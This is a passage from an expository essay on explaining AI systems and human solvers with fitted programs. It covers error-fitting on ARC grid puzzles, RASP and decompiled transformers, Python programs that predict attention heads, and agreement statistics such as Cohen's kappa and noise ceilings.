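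Repeating the search with a neutral prompt and disguised variable names would be more informative, because it would show whether the table sizes stay the same. Another test could use a new bot that endlessly repeats rock, rock, paper, rock, scissors, paper, paper, scissors, scissors. In this sequence every move follows every other move, and itself, equally often, so a table with nine entries is useless, but the last two moves always determine the next one. GPT 5.1's program should learn to beat this bot, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's should do little better than chance. If the real Gemini 2.5 Pro won easily, its program's smaller table would reflect the 15 bots it faced rather than a limit on the patterns the model can use.

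## Programs fitted to wrong answers on grid puzzles

LeGris and colleagues took thousands of mistakes that people and two language models had made on grid puzzles. For each mistake, they looked for a small change to the correct rule that would produce it. They therefore fitted each program to a single wrong answer, whereas each program in the rock-paper-scissors study had to predict thousands of moves.

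The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, and work the same way. Each usually shows two to five example pairs of grids, and the solver draws the output for a new grid one cell at a time.

In one puzzle, the output is twice as wide and twice as tall as the input. The input appears unchanged in the top left quarter. Going clockwise, each further quarter contains the input turned by another 90 degrees. With numbers for colours and a made-up 2×2 input, the correct output and two wrong ones look like this:

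```
input     correct      copied       mirrored

1 2       1 2 3 1      1 2 1 2      1 2 2 1
3 4       3 4 4 2      3 4 3 4      3 4 4 3
          2 4 4 3      1 2 1 2      3 4 4 3
          1 3 2 1      3 4 3 4      1 2 2 1
```

Some people copied the input four times, and others mirrored it where they should have rotated it. Both mistakes were among the most common on this puzzle.

### Why wrong answers are informative

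Everyone who solves a puzzle submits the same grid, so correct answers can't show how solvers differ. A correct answer doesn't even prove that the solver found the rule. If the input above had been 1 2 over 2 3, mirroring and rotating would have given the same output, so a solver could have used the wrong rule and still been correct. With 1 2 over 3 4, the two rules give different outputs, so the wrong grid shows that the solver probably mirrored.

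People also tend to make the same mistakes. In one puzzle in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), more people made one of a few common errors than found the answer. This would be very unlikely if they had coloured cells at random.

But some wrong answers don't come from a rule. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which used similar puzzles, found that many human errors were careless slips, such as an output grid one row too small. Some people gave up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input. Others clearly understood the idea but applied it incorrectly.

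The human answers come from an earlier experiment. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and gave each of them a few puzzles from a set of 800. Participants had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

For the new study, LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of the displayed grids, and answers that differed from the correct output in only one or two cells. These made up 18% of the 9,449 wrong answers. They also left out 31 puzzles because they had no correct program for them. This left 7,402 wrong answers to 723 puzzles. Some of these are probably careless slips, because the filter for near misses only compares grids of the same size. If a person understood the rule but drew one row too few, their answer would stay in the data, and the search might find a "rule" that subtracts one from the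 height.

### Editing a correct program

The method starts from a correct program for each puzzle. An open-source DSL with 160 operations came with hand-written programs for 400 of the puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for 361 of the others. Each line applies one operation and names the result. In this style, a program for the rotation puzzle could look like this, where `I` is the input and `O` the output:

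```python
x1 = rot90(I)          # turn the input 90 degrees clockwise
x2 = rot180(I)
x3 = rot270(I)
x4 = hconcat(I, x1)    # top half: two grids side by side
x5 = hconcat(x3, x2)   # bottom half
O  = vconcat(x4, x5)   # one half above the other
```

The search then takes three steps for each wrong answer:

1. Show a language model the DSL, the puzzle, the correct program and the wrong grid. Ask it to edit a few lines so that the program produces the wrong grid. Do this five times each with a limit of 2, 4 and 8 lines, for 15 attempts in all.
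2. Apply the edits, and delete every line that no longer affects the output.
3. Run the program on the test input and keep it if the output matches the wrong grid. If the grid has ten or more cells, up to two of them may differ.

Two edits make the program produce the answer of the person who copied the input four times. The fourth line becomes `x4 = hconcat(I, I)` and the last becomes `O = vconcat(x4, x4)`. The lines defining `x1`, `x2`, `x3` and `x5` are then unused, and removing them leaves a two-line program. For the person who mirrored the input, the edits replace rotations with reflections, and the program stays the same length.

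The limits on edits are meant to keep each program close to the correct rule, but they barely constrain short programs. With a limit of eight edited lines, the language model could rewrite all of this six-line program.

### Half of the errors have a matching program

The search found at least one matching program for 49.1% of the human errors. If every cell had to match, the figure would be 42.7%. If we include the wrong answers the researchers filtered out, the programs account for 38% of all human errors.

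These percentages are the share of errors for which the search found any program. They are not agreement rates, because each program has only one input to match.

For comparison, the researchers tried every possible one-line change to the 400 hand-written programs. This produced 16.7 million programs, of which 9.4 million ran successfully. Together, these matched 25.8% of the human errors on those puzzles, while the language model's edits matched about 52% of the same errors. Trying every combination of edits soon becomes impractical, because with about 42,000 one-line changes per puzzle, there must be hundreds of millions of ways to make two.

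The researchers tested two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran GPT-OSS at high, medium and low reasoning effort. Each made ten attempts at each of the 400 puzzles that have hand-written programs. The search found a program for 51.5% of Qwen's errors, and for 54.4%, 59.3% and 62.8% of GPT-OSS's errors at high, medium and low effort. We shouldn't read much into small differences between people and models, because Gemini 3 Pro proposed the edits for people's errors on these puzzles and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for the models' errors.

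The method also needs a solver that makes mistakes. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Studying such a model would require harder puzzles and correct programs for them.

The programs cover half of the errors, which is similar to a result from research on children's arithmetic. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that computer systems for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children. But their task was harder, because a diagnosis had to account for a child's answers to a whole set of problems.

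### Are the wrong rules simpler?

The main finding is that the programs matching human errors are shorter than the correct ones, by 19.1% on average across the 400 puzzles with hand-written programs. In one extreme case, the correct rule was to try eight rotations and reflections of a shape and choose the one that fitted its surroundings. Some people seem to have used the same rotation or reflection regardless of the surroundings. Replacing the choice with a fixed operation made 14 lines of the program unnecessary.

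The method is biased towards short programs because an edit can replace a line or make it redundant but cannot add one. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran the same search with the correct grid as the target. The resulting programs were 5.2% shorter than the originals. The researchers attribute the remaining 13.9 percentage points of shortening to the human errors. On the other puzzles, the difference was 21.5 points.

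This control probably removes only part of the bias. A program that produces the correct grid needs no edits. To produce a wrong grid, the language model must break part of the program, and breaking one line often makes others redundant, whatever the person was thinking. A better baseline would be the average length of programs that random edits have broken. The researchers have millions of these from their exhaustive search, but don't report how much shorter these programs are.

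They also report that weaker solvers simplify more. The table gives the results for the 400 puzzles with hand-written programs. "Extra shortening" is the difference from the control, in percentage points. The last two columns give shares of the errors that have a matching program.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening | Program fits none of the examples | Unclassifiable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
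| People | 60% | 13.9 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 14.7 | 59% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 15.3 | 60% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 21.1 | 79% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 24.5 | 84% | 33% |

For GPT-OSS, less reasoning goes with shorter programs, and the researchers suggest that limited resources push a solver towards simpler rules. People don't fit this trend well, because they solved fewer puzzles than Qwen but their programs show slightly less extra shortening. On the 56 puzzles where every solver made errors, the researchers found a strong correlation between accuracy and shortening, but it is based on only five data points, three of them from the same model.

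The last column suggests another explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the programs by the kind of mistake they contained, and labelled them "unclassifiable" if it found no recognisable relationship to the correct program. The researchers describe many of these unclassifiable programs as short and degenerate. For human errors, they were 46% shorter than the correct program, compared with roughly 13% for all the other kinds combined. If the same holds for GPT-OSS, the rise in unclassifiable programs from 10% at high effort to 33% at low effort would by itself account for about 8 of the 9 points of extra shortening. So with less reasoning, GPT-OSS may mostly be giving more answers that have little to do with the correct rule, rather than simpler versions of it.

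This also makes the coverage figures harder to interpret. The search found programs for more of GPT-OSS's errors at low effort than at high effort, but the programs for low-effort errors look less like rules anyone would infer from the puzzle.

### Rules that fit some of the examples

A solver sees several worked examples before answering, so we can also check the program against those examples. If the program describes the rule the solver inferred, we might expect it to reproduce at least some of them.

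In one puzzle, the solver has to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third. A person might notice it, be satisfied and stop checking. The researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for a rule that is good enough.

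Over all 800 puzzles, however, only 20.9% of the human errors with a matching program had one that fitted some of the examples, and another 1.7% had one that fitted them all. For the other 77.4%, the program fitted none of the examples that the person had seen. (The researchers averaged over the alternatives when an error had several matching programs.)

Some of these programs may still describe what the person did. Copying the input four times fits no example in the rotation puzzle unless an input looks the same after every turn, yet a person could easily notice the four quarters and miss the rotation. The program gets the size and layout right, but that doesn't count in the check. Other programs are less plausible. Suppose a person chose the wrong shape and coloured it to match, but the program always uses green. The program would reproduce this answer but fail on examples with other colours,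 and it would leave out how the person chose the colour.

Programs that fitted only some of the examples more often fitted the first ones on the screen (36%) than the last (16%). This may be because people work through the examples in order and stop early. But the researchers point out that puzzle designers may put the simpler examples first, in which case a rule that ignores a later complication would fit the early ones anyway.

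The models' results lend some support to this second explanation. On the 56 shared puzzles, reported in the main text, only GPT-OSS at high effort fits the first examples more often than the last. On the full set of puzzles, reported in the supplement, GPT-OSS does so at every level of effort, while Qwen shows almost no difference. If the order of difficulty in the puzzles causes the pattern, we would expect to see it in very different kinds of solvers. Shuffling the examples for each solver could test this.

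### Planted errors and program aliasing

LeGris and colleagues tested their method on errors whose cause they knew. They made simple mechanical edits to correct programs, ran the edited programs to get wrong grids, and checked by hand that each error was of the intended kind. This gave 148 planted errors, all within three line edits of the correct program. With up to three edits allowed, the search found a matching program for 147 of them.

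It found the exact planted program in only about two-thirds of cases. In the rest, it found a different program that gave the same wrong grid. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel and Hausknecht, 2018) calls this "program aliasing", meaning that many programs may satisfy the same specification, especially when it consists of a few examples.

In one puzzle from the study, single coloured cells must grow into 3×3 squares of a new colour. In the wrong answer, the centre of each square keeps its old colour. One program produces this by recolouring only the background cells around the centre. Another draws a ring around the centre but leaves out the step that fills in the centre. The first program suggests that the person applied the rule to too few cells, and the second suggests that the person forgot a step.

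These two programs might not be functionally equivalent, although the researchers use that term for such programs. If two of the coloured cells were next to each other, the first program would leave the neighbour alone because it isn't background, but the second would paint over it. Some aliases differ only in how they are written and give the same output on every input, so they do no harm to predictions, while others agree on one grid and disagree on another. The researchers don't report how many aliases were of each kind, though one could find out by running each pair on more inputs.

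Aliasing occurs even with several examples. In *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) wrote programs that manipulate lists of numbers and generated sets of five input-output examples for each. When they drew the inputs at random from a safe range, 15% of the sets also fitted a non-equivalent program. For instance, if the largest number is third in all five lists, "take the largest" and "take the third" give the same answers. When they chose varied inputs, the figure fell to 4%.

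Clymo and colleagues found mostly shorter alternatives to the original program, but they did not look for longer ones. The puzzle programs can't be longer than the correct program either. If a person followed a complicated wrong rule, the search may well have found a simpler program that gives the same answer, which would exaggerate how much people simplify.

Aliasing also makes it harder to classify mistakes. Gemini named the right kind of mistake 85% of the time when given the planted programs, 76% when given the programs that the search found, and 57% when the search had found an alias. The most common label for human errors was "attribute misselection", at 45%, though this is a rough estimate given how often mistakes were mislabelled. The label means that the solver applied the right operation but took a colour, size or other property from the wrong source, such as the rightmost shape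 instead of the rarest.

The planted errors show that the search rarely misses a program within three simple edits, so most of the human errors with no matching program probably have no such program. People may have followed a rule more elaborate than the correct one, which the method can't express because it never adds lines, or they may have followed no consistent rule.

### One answer for each program

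The planted errors show how often the search finds a program when one exists, but not how often it finds one for a grid that no such rule produced. The language model sees the wrong grid before it writes the edits and has 15 attempts to match it. It couldn't reproduce a random pattern of colours in a few lines, but real wrong answers usually look like the correct output with something moved, missing or in the wrong colour. A program that draws the correct output is easy to edit to make those changes.

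Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test on arbitrary wrong grids. A simple test would be to recolour or move a randomly chosen shape in each correct output and run the same search. If the search found programs for 10% of these altered grids, the 49% for human errors would be good evidence that many people followed rules close to the correct one. The 49% would be very weak evidence if the rate for altered grids were 45%.

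The study also doesn't test whether a program predicts a second answer by the same solver. This would mean running the program on a new input and comparing its output with the solver's answer, which isn't possible with the human data. Participants could try the same puzzle again, but only after hearing that their answer was wrong, which gave them a reason to change their rule.

The human data also include participants' written descriptions of their solutions. In the original experiment, LeGris and colleagues asked for these after the first attempt, before participants knew whether it was right. A description such as "the shape on the right is red" would support the program that chooses the rightmost shape. The new study doesn't report comparing its programs with these descriptions. Anyone who did so would have to leave the prompt's optional description field empty, so that the descriptions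 couldn't influence the programs.

Part of the data for a second-answer test already exists for the language models. Some puzzles have more than one test input, and the researchers collected the models' answers to all of them but analysed only the answers to the first. One could run each fitted program on the second input and check whether its output matches the model's answer to that input.

A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because the model answered each input separately and may have followed a different rule each time. After filtering, Qwen's wrong answers were 575 grids for 145 puzzles, and 457 of the grids were distinct, so its mistakes often varied from run to run even on the same input. A program that matches one of these grids describes at most one run of Qwen, not what Qwen generally does with the puzzle.

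Children's mistakes vary too. *Repair Theory*, a summary of work on subtraction errors, quotes VanLehn's 1990 observation that pupils "shift back and forth among bugs". VanLehn explains that pupils have a stable but incomplete procedure, and when they get stuck they improvise, not always in the same way. If puzzle solvers also do this, a program could describe a solver's first answer correctly and still fail on the second.

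A better test would have the solver apply one rule to several new inputs at once, with no feedback in between. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) provides code that generates new examples for all 400 puzzles that have hand-written programs. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) warns that these examples may be much more varied than the originals, so a researcher would have to choose inputs that resemble the originals. The researcher could then put ten inputs for the rotation puzzle in a single prompt, fit a program to the model's first wrong grid, and count how many of the model's other nine grids the program reproduces.

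## Replacing attention heads and small networks with code

Researchers can come close to checking which rule a neural network applied, because a computer can record every number the network calculates. They can also replace one part of the network with a program and see whether the network still works. This tests mechanistic faithfulness more directly than comparing final answers does. It has worked best on small networks trained on toy rules. In real language models, researchers have mostly tried it on single attention heads.

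### What an attention head does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains feed-forward networks, which process every token separately, and attention heads, which move information between tokens.

For each token, a head first calculates how much attention to give to that token and to every earlier one. It then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the attention:

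```
attention(i, j)     =  exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, k)) for k = 1 to i

output at token i   =  sum over j of  attention(i, j) × information from token j
```

The attention values form a matrix with a row for each token. For the text "Lily dropped her", an imaginary head might have this one:

```
           Lily   dropped   her
Lily       1.0
dropped    0.8    0.2
her        0.7    0.1       0.2
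```

Each row adds up to 1. The top right is empty because models such as GPT-2 can't use later tokens. The matrix shows that "her" receives most of its information from "Lily", but not what that information is. It could be that Lily is a name, that she is female or that she is the subject of the sentence. A separate set of learned numbers in the head determines what information is passed on.

### Networks designed to be readable

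Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its `select` operation compares every pair of positions and returns a grid of yes-or-no values, much like an attention matrix. Its `aggregate` operation collects information from the selected positions. This RASP program counts how often each letter of a string occurs:

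```
same   =  select(tokens, tokens, ==)    # which positions hold the same letter?
count  =  selector_width(same)          # how many such positions are there?
```

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes RASP as a domain-specific language for specifying a transformer's weights in readable form. For example, a RASP program that counts how often each letter appears in its input returns 1, 2, 2, 1 for "abbc". A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into working transformers.

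Even if a RASP program can solve a task, a transformer trained on that task may not use it. Weiss and colleagues found that RASP helped predict how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but the similarity between the attention in their programs and in trained transformers varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the two matched only partially for reversing a string.

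A transformer can be trained in a form that a computer can translate into code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, limited each head to reading a few named variables and following a simple matching rule. Early in training a head can blend several options, but training gradually forces it to settle on one. The finished network can then be converted into Python code that gives the same outputs.

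On five of seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, the best of these Transformer Programs were more than 99% accurate. But the inputs had at most 8 or 16 tokens, and accuracy fell on longer ones. In the hardest setting, ordinary transformers did better by more than 50 percentage points. The method also worked on one naturalistic task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. Its F1 score was 76, compared with 71 for an ordinary transformer and 66 for a baseline that labelled each word without using its context.

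The code is exact but often hard to follow. One sorting program has about 300 lines, and one of its heads attends to a 1 when the program fills the early positions and to a 4 when it fills most of the later ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading the programs for complex tasks as collections of small, understandable functions rather than as single algorithms.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained such programs and counted how many complete answers were right. A program that ranks values by how often they occur got 83% of its output tokens right but only 16% of its complete answers. Another program, which counts how often each value occurs, got every test answer right but failed when the input was seven copies of the number 4. It counted seven correctly but output six, because seven was never an answer in the training examples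 and so was not one of the program's possible outputs.

This fault was easy to find because the code was readable. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, all five were correct on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. The ranking programs, at more than 2,000 lines each, were much harder to understand. The researchers could explain particular mistakes but could not work out the whole algorithm.

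### Extracting code from ordinary small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted Python from ordinary recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, finds a very small network that performs a task perfectly and, on many inputs, records the numbers that the network carries forward as its memory. If the task requires only a few distinct memory states, the recorded numbers form tight clusters. For adding two binary numbers, they formed four clusters, which represent two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS then searches for short formulas that give the next state. With `c` and `d` as the two digits in a column and `b` as the carry, it found:

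```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d          # digit of the answer: 1 if an odd number of them are 1
next_b = b + c + d > 1      # carry: true if at least two of them are 1
```

This is ordinary column-by-column addition. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, since superseded, couldn't solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks their networks didn't learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from extracting the program. Some networks were too noisy to form clean clusters. Others stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states, for example when finding the most frequent number in a list.

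Transformers find it easier to represent such quantities because a head can average over a whole string. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers built like GPT-2 and trained in the ordinary way. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP. Each route that information can take through the heads gets its own variable, and the entries of most variables stand for particular tokens or positions.
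2. Remove as many parts of the program as possible while keeping its predictions close to the transformer's.
3. Replace the remaining tables of numbers with named operations, such as "same token" or "previous position", wherever the predictions survive the change.

The first step produces very long programs because the number of routes multiplies with every layer. A one-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string became 56 lines of code, and a four-layer one became 16,201,616 lines. The second step reduced both to equivalent three-line programs, which calculate each character's share of the string and choose the character with the largest.

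Another program copies a list in which no number repeats. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the transformer has just written 23. One head has already recorded the previous number at each position. A second head finds the position where that record is 23 and copies the number there, which is 6. Interpretability researchers had already found this two-step mechanism by hand in language models and call it an induction head.

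Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the transformer's complete answer on at least 90% of inputs. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one transformer still worked on the longer inputs, and the method found programs for all eight. On the other three (addition, copying lists with repeats, and checking whether a string has an even number of ones), no transformer handled the longer inputs and the method found no program.

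They also trained transformers on 17 formal languages, each defined by rules for which strings of symbols are allowed. Fourteen of the transformers handled the longer inputs, and the method found programs for nine of these. The other five depended on layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's numbers according to how spread out they are. The rewriting requires a fixed rescaling, so the method may be missing short programs for these five.

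Some of the failures on the remaining transformers may have come from the test, which required a program to match a transformer on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long ones on which the transformer's mistakes might be erratic. Huang and colleagues therefore took six transformers that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and looked for programs that matched them only up to 50. They found programs for three. The method found no short program for the other three, even though their answers to a task with a simple rule were almost entirely correct.

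A program extracted this way is better evidence of how a transformer works than one fitted to its answers, because the program consists of parts of the transformer itself. But each transformer had learned only one synthetic task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, though it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

### Writing Python for the heads of real models

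Hayes and colleagues gave up exactness so that they could study larger models. They wrote programs for all 1,664 attention heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, all of which newer models have long surpassed. Each program takes a text and predicts one head's attention matrix, without using any of the model's internal numbers. The method works like this:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record each head's attention matrices.
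2. Describe the strongest 2.5% of the attention values in a prompt, and ask a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function that reproduces the pattern.
3. Score the function, show the language model where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Compare each head with the whole library of programs and choose the one that fits best.

The library cost about $150 to produce. Some heads have very simple patterns. For one head in GPT-2's first layer, each token in the example sentence gives about 97% or more of its attention to itself. The line `np.eye(n)`, which makes a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, would reproduce this pattern almost perfectly.

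The score is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the real and predicted matrices cell by cell:

```
IoU  =  sum of min(real, predicted) over all cells / sum of max(real, predicted) over all cells
```

Take the first two tokens of "Lily dropped her", and a program that always attends to the first token:

```
real          predicted      smaller value     larger value

1.0   0       1.0   0        1.0   0           1.0   0
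0.8   0.2     1.0   0        0.8   0           1.0   0.2
```

The smaller values add up to 1.8 and the larger ones to 2.2, so the IoU is 0.82. The program put 90% of the attention in the right place. In general, if the share in the right place is `m`, the IoU is `m / (2 - m)`. An IoU of 0.61 means about 76% of the attention is in the right place.

The paper gives two different sets of average scores for the best program in the library:

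| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 79% | Not given | Not given |

The main text also reports that choosing the best program raised the averages by 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama, which matches the appendix. For Llama-3B, the main text reports the highest average, but the appendix describes its scores as "generally moderate" and weaker than GPT-2's. In both, the programs fit BERT worst. BERT is the only one of the four models that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

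The program that best fitted a head had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 (all but six heads) and 99.9% in TinyLlama (all but one). Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also means that the language model was usually bad at explaining the head it had been shown, and that the good scores depend on having a large library of programs to choose from.

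Many heads may share a program because they do very little. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to move must still attend to something, often the first token. Such a head is called an attention sink. Programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. Hayes and colleagues compared their library with random attention and evenly spread attention, but not with a single program that always chooses the first token. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the rest of the library adds.

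The programs can also call spaCy, a software library that labels the grammatical role of each word. Its usual labellers are trained neural networks, so a program that relies on them leaves part of what it does unexplained. The same is true of a program that uses a language model to judge a condition.

### Replacing a head or deleting it

Hayes and colleagues tested the programs inside the models by replacing the real attention matrices with the predicted ones while the models ran, starting with the heads whose programs had the highest IoU. They then measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between ten equally likely tokens. With 25% of heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity was "as low as" 16%, which would turn a perplexity of 10 into 11.6.

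They compared this with two other changes. One was to give heads programs from the wrong category, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. This comparison is weak because a wrong program can do more harm than no program. The head still moves information, but from the wrong tokens.

Deleting the heads, by setting their output to zero, is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every fraction of heads tested, so the programs preserved something useful. In TinyLlama, the two methods had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the heads they replaced first are largely attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect.

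The researchers also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a text |
| PIQA | Physical common sense |
| SciQ | Science questions |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions |
| Social IQA | Social situations |
| COPA | Causes and effects |

They report that replacing up to 30–40% of heads did not significantly reduce performance. They conclude from this that their method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads.

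The comparison with deletion undermines this conclusion for two of the models. On the benchmarks, deleting heads did about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were deleted or replaced. If deleting a head doesn't change a model's score, the score can't show whether a program reproduces what the head did. The benchmarks are also too small to detect modest losses. Each score comes from 200 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

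A more informative measure would be the share of the damage from deletion that the programs prevent:

```
share prevented  =  1 - (perplexity increase with programs / perplexity increase with deletion)
```

If deleting a set of heads raised perplexity by 40% and replacing them with programs raised it by 16%, the programs would have prevented 60% of the increase. If deletion also raised it by only 16%, the programs would have prevented none of the increase, even though perplexity with the programs would be the same in both cases.

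Hayes and colleagues found that programs with a higher IoU raised perplexity less when they replaced a head. This suggests that IoU measures something relevant, but attention sinks could produce the same pattern. Sinks are easy to predict, so their programs score well, and easy to remove, so replacing them raises perplexity only slightly. Repeating the analysis only on heads whose deletion clearly harms the model would distinguish between the two explanations.

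The programs also replace only the part of a head that determines which tokens it takes information from. The head's own learned numbers still determine what information it takes. Suppose two heads both attend to the previous token, but one passes on its spelling and the other its grammatical role. The same program would describe both heads' attention perfectly, and a reader would not learn from it that the heads do different jobs. A successful replacement does show that a simple calculation on the text can replace the head's method of selecting tokens.

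The researchers used the same collection of children's stories to write the programs and to measure perplexity. The benchmarks contain other kinds of text, but their scores barely change when many heads are removed. Measuring perplexity on news reports or computer code would better test whether the programs work outside stories.

### Rules for the information a head moves

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar, Wettig and Chen (2025) tried to describe both where each head attends and what information it passes on in an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders to divide the output of every head into features, or recurring patterns. For each feature, they looked for pairs of tokens where the later token attends strongly to the earlier one and the information from the earlier token activates the feature. They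 calculated both the attention and the activation from the model's weights.

One feature in the first layer responds to "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text. This is a skip-gram rule, which requires one token to appear anywhere after another. The researchers could describe most features well with around 100 such rules each, though the rules worked less well in later layers.

Some features also depend on certain words being absent. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" elsewhere in the text suppresses it by drawing attention away from "://". To test such cases in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added up to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of suitable texts, and the features' activity fell as the number of copies rose. Someone who read only the texts that activate a feature would probably miss these exceptions.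 It is unclear how common they are, since the paper variously reports that they affect over a quarter of features, over a third, and a majority.

A few features depend on counts. One responds more strongly the more often "games" appears, so a rule that only checks whether the word is present can't describe it fully.

The test of the skip-gram rules was fairly easy. For each feature, the rules had to distinguish the 100 texts that activated it most strongly from 100 texts that didn't activate it at all. Ordinary text is harder because it also contains many weak activations. Most features are inactive most of the time, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. Friedman and colleagues didn't put the rules back into GPT-2 to see whether the model still worked.

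Each rule is short enough for anyone to understand, but there are many of them. The researchers sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2's 144 heads. At 100 rules per feature, describing that sample alone would take about 1.4 million rules, which would still not cover the feed-forward networks or how heads in different layers work together.

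## Testing a program on new inputs

An agreement rate can be high because one answer is very common, low because the model's answers vary, or inflated because the researcher kept whichever program scored best. The researcher can check all three with little effort, so she should do so before collecting answers under new conditions or recruiting people to read the program.

### Common answers

A program that always gives the most common answer can score well, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement rate with chance agreement, which is how often program and model would agree if each kept its own mix of answers but gave them independently:

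```
kappa  =  (agreement rate - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The support analyst's keyword program agreed with the model on 92% of 200 messages. The model labelled 15% of the messages urgent and the program 12%, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.12 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 0.766, and kappa is 0.154 / 0.234 = 0.66. A program that always returns "not urgent" agrees with the model on 85% of the messages but has a kappa of zero.

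In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 200 written answers into three categories and agreed on 86.5% of them, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.745. On a yes-or-no question about the same answers, they agreed on 97%, but kappa rose only to 0.841. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 47% for the three categories and 81% for the yes-or-no question.

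Kappa still combines two kinds of error that may have very different consequences, so the company also needs the agreement rate for each of the model's labels. Here the rates are 97% for "not urgent" and 63% for "urgent".

When a task has right answers, a program can also score well by always giving them. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, such a program agrees with it 90% of the time without describing anything particular to that model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models, including Qwen-3.5-9B, predict the labels that text classifiers gave to film reviews, short biographies and other texts. They tested on equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified texts, so that always predicting the correct label would score 50%.

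Yet the language models scored above 70% on several data sets when given only the task and the label names. To reach 70%, they had to predict at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Perhaps many models misclassify the same ambiguous texts in the same way. An analyst can therefore have an unrelated model do the task and count how often it agrees with the target. If her program agrees with the target no more often than the unrelated model does, its score isn't evidence that it captures anything specific to the target.

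### Answers that vary

Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each yes-or-no question 80% of the time, so the noise ceiling for a program with fixed answers is 80%. Two runs of the model agree 68% of the time, because both give the usual answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both give the other answer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A program with an agreement rate of 76% would therefore predict the model better than a second run would.

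Running every question twice gives only a rough idea of the ceiling. If the model always gave the same answer to 36% of questions and tossed a coin on the rest, two runs would also agree 68% of the time, but no fixed program could score above 68%. In general, if two runs agree at a rate `r`, the ceiling for yes-or-no questions lies in this range:

```
r   ≤   noise ceiling   ≤   (1 + square root of (2r - 1)) / 2
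```

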